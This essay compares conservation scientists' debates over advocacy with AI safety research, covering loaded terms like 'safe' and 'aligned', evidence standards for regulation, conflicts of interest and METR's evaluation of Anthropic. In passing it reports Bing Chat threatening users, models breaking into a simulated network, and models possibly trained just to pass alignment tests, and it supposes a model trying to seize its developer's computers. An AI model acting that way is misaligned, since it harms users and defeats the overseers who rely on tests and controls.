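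Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should show its value beyond its relationships with AI companies. Their article, too, has a note above it saying they are writing in their personal capacity. Such a note makes clear that the writers' employers aren't responsible for the opinion. It is less useful for deciding how far to trust that opinion, because "personal capacity" doesn't reveal what the writer's other capacity is.

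Keeping the roles separate in the audience's mind is much harder. Bengio gave both sets of answers to the same reporter in an interview about the report's launch, and the reporter presumably wanted to talk to him that day because he chairs the report. He is like the owl biologist in a small logging town whom everyone knows as a scientist. He can say which of his claims have the report's authority, but he can't stop people from giving his other claims the same weight.

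Transformer's article carefully marks the change of role in its text, but its headline is Bengio's remark about policymakers, and the line below introduces the report he chairs. A minister who reads only those two lines will probably think the report recommends action.

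## Do the conservation arguments carry over to AI safety?

Much of the conservation dispute carries over to AI safety, as Bengio's two roles suggest, but there are large differences. People agree more about what AI safety researchers should prevent than about what a forest should be like. Compared with conservation scientists, AI safety researchers have much worse evidence about how likely the harm is, and AI companies control a good deal of that evidence.

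### "Safe", "aligned" and "acceptable"

Lackey objects to the term "healthy ecosystem" because it sounds like a finding but contains a preference. "Safe" has the same problem. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 requests for help making a weapon, and it refuses 998. The count is a finding, but calling the model safe adds the judgements that two failures are few enough and that weapons are the harm that matters. Someone who worries about teenagers growing dependent on chatbots might call the model unsafe however many of those requests it refused.

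"Aligned" is more like "degraded", which becomes factual once the writer adds "for owls". If a shop tells its chatbot never to mention a rival's lower price, and a customer asks who is cheapest, the chatbot can't do what both want. A researcher who writes "aligned with the shop's instructions" makes a claim that others can test. If she writes only "aligned", readers may assume that the model does what they would want, or what is right.

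"Acceptable risk" is probably the least misleading of these terms, since accepting a risk is clearly a choice. But it leaves out who accepts the risk, and readers of a technical report could mistake it for something the engineers calculated. "The risk the company is willing to take" would be clearer.

Words like "safe" should do less harm than "healthy ecosystem" when people use them about the worst outcomes. Clear-cutting a forest is bad for voles but good for deer, and some people prefer deer, whereas hardly anyone prefers an AI model that helps terrorists. But "safe" also covers lesser harms, such as unfair hiring software, and people disagree about which of these deserve a regulator's attention. The word can also favour industry. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about AI safety can steer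 oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies.

Machine learning also has a rough counterpart to the count of loaded language in conservation journals. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a study by Birhane and colleagues of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. The papers expressed performance-related values far more often than user rights or ethical principles. Casper and his co-authors infer that AI researchers may be predisposed to produce evidence of AI's benefits rather than its harms. That doesn't quite follow, because someone can praise a faster algorithm without understating its harms. But the study suggests that AI safety researchers work within a larger field with other priorities, whereas the referees of a conservation paper mostly want to save the species too. Safety claims may therefore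 get more unsympathetic readers, which should help to catch mistakes.

### Pielke's rule and three AI questions

Pielke tells scientists to stick to facts only when people share the relevant values and uncertainty is low. For three questions about AI, his rule gives roughly this:

| Question | Shared values? | Low uncertainty? | What the rule recommends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has a model crossed a stated danger threshold? | Mostly, if people accept the threshold | Sometimes | Answer the question, if the evidence is clear |
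| How much risk is acceptable? | No | No | Advocate openly or broker |
| Should companies pause AI development? | On survival, yes. On what to give up for it, no | No | Advocate openly or broker |

Whoever writes a threshold makes most of the value judgements in advance, so testers can concentrate on the facts. This works well when the facts are clear, as they were when OpenAI's models broke into AISI's simulated network in every completed run. It works less well for the speed of AI research. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97,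 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave different impressions, as "degraded" and "changed" do. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be on either side of a threshold set at exactly two.

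The answer also depends on whether the threshold includes causes of acceleration other than AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI then adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the rate of progress, which gives a rate of about 1.7 from AI alone. A threshold of two could therefore look almost met if it includes all causes, or some way off if it includes only AI. An evaluator who has to answer yes or no again faces the problem of inductive risk. She can avoid much of it by giving the range and saying which definition she used.

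**Acceptable risk.** Wilhere could put a price on each percentage point of the spotted owl's chance of survival because biologists have models of owl populations. Nobody has a comparable model for a catastrophe caused by AI. Even a perfect model wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable, because someone with a fatal illness might accept a lot of risk for faster medical research, while a healthy parent of small children might accept almost none.

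The rule puts the question of whether to pause AI development in its second step, where researchers should either advocate openly or set out the options. The question can look like tornado politics because nearly everyone in the debate wants to live, as does everyone in Pielke's auditorium. A researcher who thinks AI could soon kill everybody may find it strange that people want to discuss economic growth first. But the people in the auditorium can find out where the tornado is, and sheltering takes an hour. People disagree about whether AI poses such a danger at all, and a pause could delay new medicines and better tools by years.

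New evidence could change many people's minds about AI safety, so this dispute isn't much like abortion politics either. Many opponents of a pause would probably reconsider if a model tried to take control of its developer's computers, and many supporters should reconsider if much stronger models work for ten years without any such attempt. By contrast, a new owl count won't change a birdwatcher's belief that owls matter. Because more of the disagreement about AI is about facts, research is more valuable there than in many conservation disputes.

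There are also many ways to slow down. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the danger of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing down. She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed one kind of training to improve safety, which a company can do by itself. Companies could also agree on a pace and let outsiders verify it, or a legislature could ban training above a certain scale. Two people who are equally afraid of AI could disagree about all of these options because they differ about whether rivals would cheat or how far to trust governments.

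### How much evidence should a rule need?

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes. Casper and colleagues quote his demand for risk management "rooted in science and fact" and a letter from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who had told him there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

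Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors had made a similar argument in a 2024 article, writing that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". They proposed that researchers first list the ways AI could cause harm, then study how much AI adds to existing risk, list possible policies, and work out which policies would suit which circumstances.

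Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, that policy should draw on evidence and help to generate it. When experts disagree about a risk, policymakers can treat the disagreement as a reason to speed up research. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that policymakers can help scientists form a consensus, including about what they don't know, though deep divisions among AI researchers will make this difficult.

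Casper and colleagues, who were answering the 2024 article, think that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from getting the evidence. Their argument runs roughly:

1. The existing evidence about AI is biased. Companies disclose it selectively, and researchers find it easier to study harms that are easy to measure or have happened before.
2. If governments wait for strong evidence, they will therefore neglect some risks.
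3. Some rules make companies produce evidence.
4. So a lack of evidence is a reason to pass those rules, not to postpone them.

For the first step, they mention Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. They also mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. The earlier flights had made engineers too confident.

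The third step depends on a distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues grant that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they want governments to adopt process rules now. They list 15 goals, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine of these in full and Britain had adopted one, by setting up an AI institute.

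Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest where only the AI company can supply the evidence. A conservation agency that doubts a timber company's owl count can send somebody into the forest, but nobody outside Microsoft can find out why Bing Chat misbehaved unless Microsoft tells them. The argument is less convincing about the burden on companies. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI. That is fair for a one-page registration form, but paying for an outside assessment may be a serious burden for a small company, and part of the dispute is how large the dangers are.

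The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and Casper both contributed to Bengio's International AI Safety Report, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussing their paper. Both groups want governments to help produce evidence. They disagree mainly about how long governments can wait before limiting what companies do.

People who demand strong evidence for such limits treat a needless rule as worse than a missed danger. In Soulé's example of New Guinea, that is a mistake, because a government can later open an unnecessary park to loggers but can't restore a forest full of species that live nowhere else. An unnecessary pause in AI is harder to undo than an unnecessary park, though, because people may die during the pause of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. So the fact that a catastrophe would be irreversible isn't enough to settle how much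 evidence to require.

Casper and colleagues also suspect that many calls for more evidence are attempts to delay. They print three quotations and ask readers to guess which one is about AI and which come from opponents of action on tobacco and climate change, and it is hard to tell. But people who doubted a danger that turned out to be imaginary would have sounded the same. The resemblance is a reason to ask people who call for more evidence what they would accept, but it doesn't show that they are stalling.

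### Probabilities of extinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the *Science* article, and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted by Casper and colleagues, they say that estimating the probability of disaster from AGI (AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) is "not meaningful" because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They think policymakers should stay noncommittal and not act on speculative estimates.

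Many species have died out, so a conservation biologist who gives a frog species a 30% chance of extinction can test her model on frogs that are already extinct. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% has no comparable data to test the estimate against. The number still sounds more scientific than "I am very worried", and a legislator who is used to extinction forecasts for owls may give it as much weight. It can therefore mislead people more than the word "healthy", which most people know is vague.

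The lack of data is a good reason to keep risk estimates out of laws, but it isn't a reason to think the risk is small, because it undermines an estimate of 0.01% as much as one of 10%. A government that takes no position also lets companies continue, which is itself a policy.

Cotra agrees with much of the diagnosis. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control, and that companies may only have trained their models to do well on alignment tests. But the researchers and executives she describes think the danger justifies slowing down, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't act on guesses. They might all agree about what nobody can measure and still disagree about who should have to prove their case, the people who want to build powerful AI or the people who want to stop them.

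### Who gains from the warning?

In conservation, the people who issue warnings and the people who would lose money from heeding them are usually on different sides. AI companies, unlike timber companies, warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe, so people can suspect them of self-interest whether they sound alarmed or reassuring.

In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) accepts that critics can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and regulatory capture (getting rules that serve the industry instead of the public). He thinks we should still take the companies' warnings seriously. He states at the top of his column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so readers can allow for any effect on his judgement.

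Many of the charges against AI safety researchers are, in effect, accusations of stealth advocacy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was supporting a programme that paid for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress's attention from AI's present harms to the risk of human extinction, and towards licensing rules that would protect the leading companies. Defenders replied that the offices supervise the fellows, and that similar fellowships have long placed scientists in Congress.

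That answers the suggestion that a donor was giving the fellows orders, but a donor who funds only people with a certain outlook doesn't need to. If the congressional office knows who pays the fellows, this isn't stealth advocacy. The office could still get a wider range of advice by taking fellows from more than one programme.

The dispute over Dan Hendrycks was more personal. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. In the summer of 2024, opponents pointed out that he had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety services, and might profit if the bill created customers for it. He said he would give up his shares, and challenged investors who opposed the bill to do the same. This dealt with his financial interest quite well, though it had no bearing on whether the bill was good.

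In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. Dario Amodei replied that the company had supported a California law whose main duties don't apply to developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This kind of reply is useful because it is about conduct, and a company that wanted to crush small competitors would be unlikely to support a rule that exempts them. Anthropic could still gain in other ways, for example if customers think a company that asks for regulation must be trustworthy. But it made its case in public, so the charge is about its motives, which are harder to judge than the law's effects.

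People who call for caution about regulation face similar charges. Casper and colleagues found that the 2024 article on evidence-based policy didn't disclose five of its seventeen authors' ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The authors later added a note that "several" of them had unlisted affiliations, without giving names. A policymaker who reads the note knows that someone has an interest but not who or what, so she can't adjust for it. Clients of Lackey's stock analyst would have the same problem if he disclosed only that somebody at his firm owned some shares.

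Tran and colleagues looked for such patterns in 2,664 comments on 40 US government dockets about AI regulation. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Using Pielke's terms, Tran and colleagues call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cited many kinds of evidence. They compare universities to science arbiters and call businesses issue advocates.

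The labels don't really follow from the data, because the researchers didn't record which policies a comment supported. A campaign group can cite court cases, government statistics and fifty papers in favour of a single ban, and a company can describe five reasonable options without citing any sources.

Their findings about self-citation are more helpful. Just 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and these 38 included civil society groups, businesses, universities and trade associations. A regulator would therefore learn more from an organisation's own record than from its type. About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which journal referees hadn't yet approved. Scott and colleagues worried about loaded words in refereed articles, but AI regulators often receive research before any referee has approved it.

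### Evidence that outsiders can't check

King's team could recheck the DNA sequences in Ramey's mouse study, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can recheck METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, and compared progress since October 2025 with progress before then.

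| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The published figures alone are consistent with the pace of progress having barely increased or almost tripled. METR's judgement that it has roughly doubled therefore depends partly on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow future research. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more of a problem, because a second team would be most useful where the evidence is ambiguous.

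Anthropic has a reason for secrecy that conservation biologists will understand. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Biologists sometimes keep the location of a rare orchid secret from collectors, but another botanist can usually get permission to visit it. A company, however, can refuse to answer outside researchers' questions, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

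Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

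METR has addressed some of this. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of the company's models. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also has its own funding, and raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

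METR's record is better evidence of its objectivity than its rules are. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own finding of low risk. People afraid to offend the company would probably not have said so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the finding.

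Evaluators still depend on the companies they evaluate. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's embedded team now works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, and Anthropic can still require redactions. The team may be completely honest in its reports, but it couldn't do this job if Anthropic asked it to leave.

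Gyges is most persuasive about METR's lack of power. A bank supervisor can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish what it finds. Publishing is enough for an organisation that answers factual questions, unless politicians start to treat METR as a regulator and decide they don't need a real one.

A second team could check the evidence without Anthropic's competitors seeing it. Casper and colleagues propose that companies give the public a redacted version of their safety documents and give the authorities the full one. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the assessment, but wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted report. Either would let a government scientist check the evidence, as King's team did with the mouse. Such a check matters more when evaluators also advise on policy, as METR's president did in written testimony to the Senate in September 2026. A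 senator can compare a biologist's recommendation with another biologist's data, but METR's public critics don't have the data they would need to check its recommendations.

### Do people trust AI scientists?

Americans had a lower opinion of AI scientists than of other scientists even before the alarms of 2026. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (2025), a study in *PNAS Nexus*, reports how a national panel of US adults rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general from 2023 to 2025. Respondents judged each group on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct themselves, and benefit to society, and AI scientists had the worst overall score.

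Most of the gap comes from one item, the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. ScienceBlog reports that AI scientists averaged 2.26 out of 5 on this item in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025, compared with 2.99 for climate scientists. AI safety researchers probably share this distrust. People who think AI scientists are reckless might welcome hearing from one who wants more caution, or they might assume that all AI scientists are alike. The overall scores can't show which, because they cover AI scientists as a single group.

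People who fear unintended consequences could want a pause, more testing before release, or just the right to sue when something goes wrong. So a legislator also can't infer from the low scores that voters would support any of these policies.

Political ideology predicted people's views of AI scientists less well than their views of climate scientists. Dror Walter, the lead author, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI had not been politicised in the US, "at least not yet". If that is still true, AI researchers have an advantage over climate scientists, whom many people associate with a party before hearing what they have to say. But the data stop in 2025. Newton describes a sudden shift in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew 159 million views and existential risk moved from the fringe to the centre of conversation. Sacks's attack on Anthropic also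 came after the study.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether AI experts lose credibility when they advocate a policy. The experiments on climate and health scientists suggest that their credibility would depend more on which policy they advocate than on whether they advocate one. Compulsory testing of new models would require nothing of most people, so it may be received like Dr Wilson's weather alerts. A ban on an AI system that people use every day at work might be received more like his compulsory flu shots.

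These are guesses, and the climate experiments leave out researchers' ties to industry, which are important in AI safety. Dr Wilson didn't work for a company that sold flu shots or coal, but many of the best-informed AI safety researchers work for the companies they want governments to regulate, and others depend on those companies for access. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving people the same warning and proposal from a company employee, an outside evaluator and a university professor.
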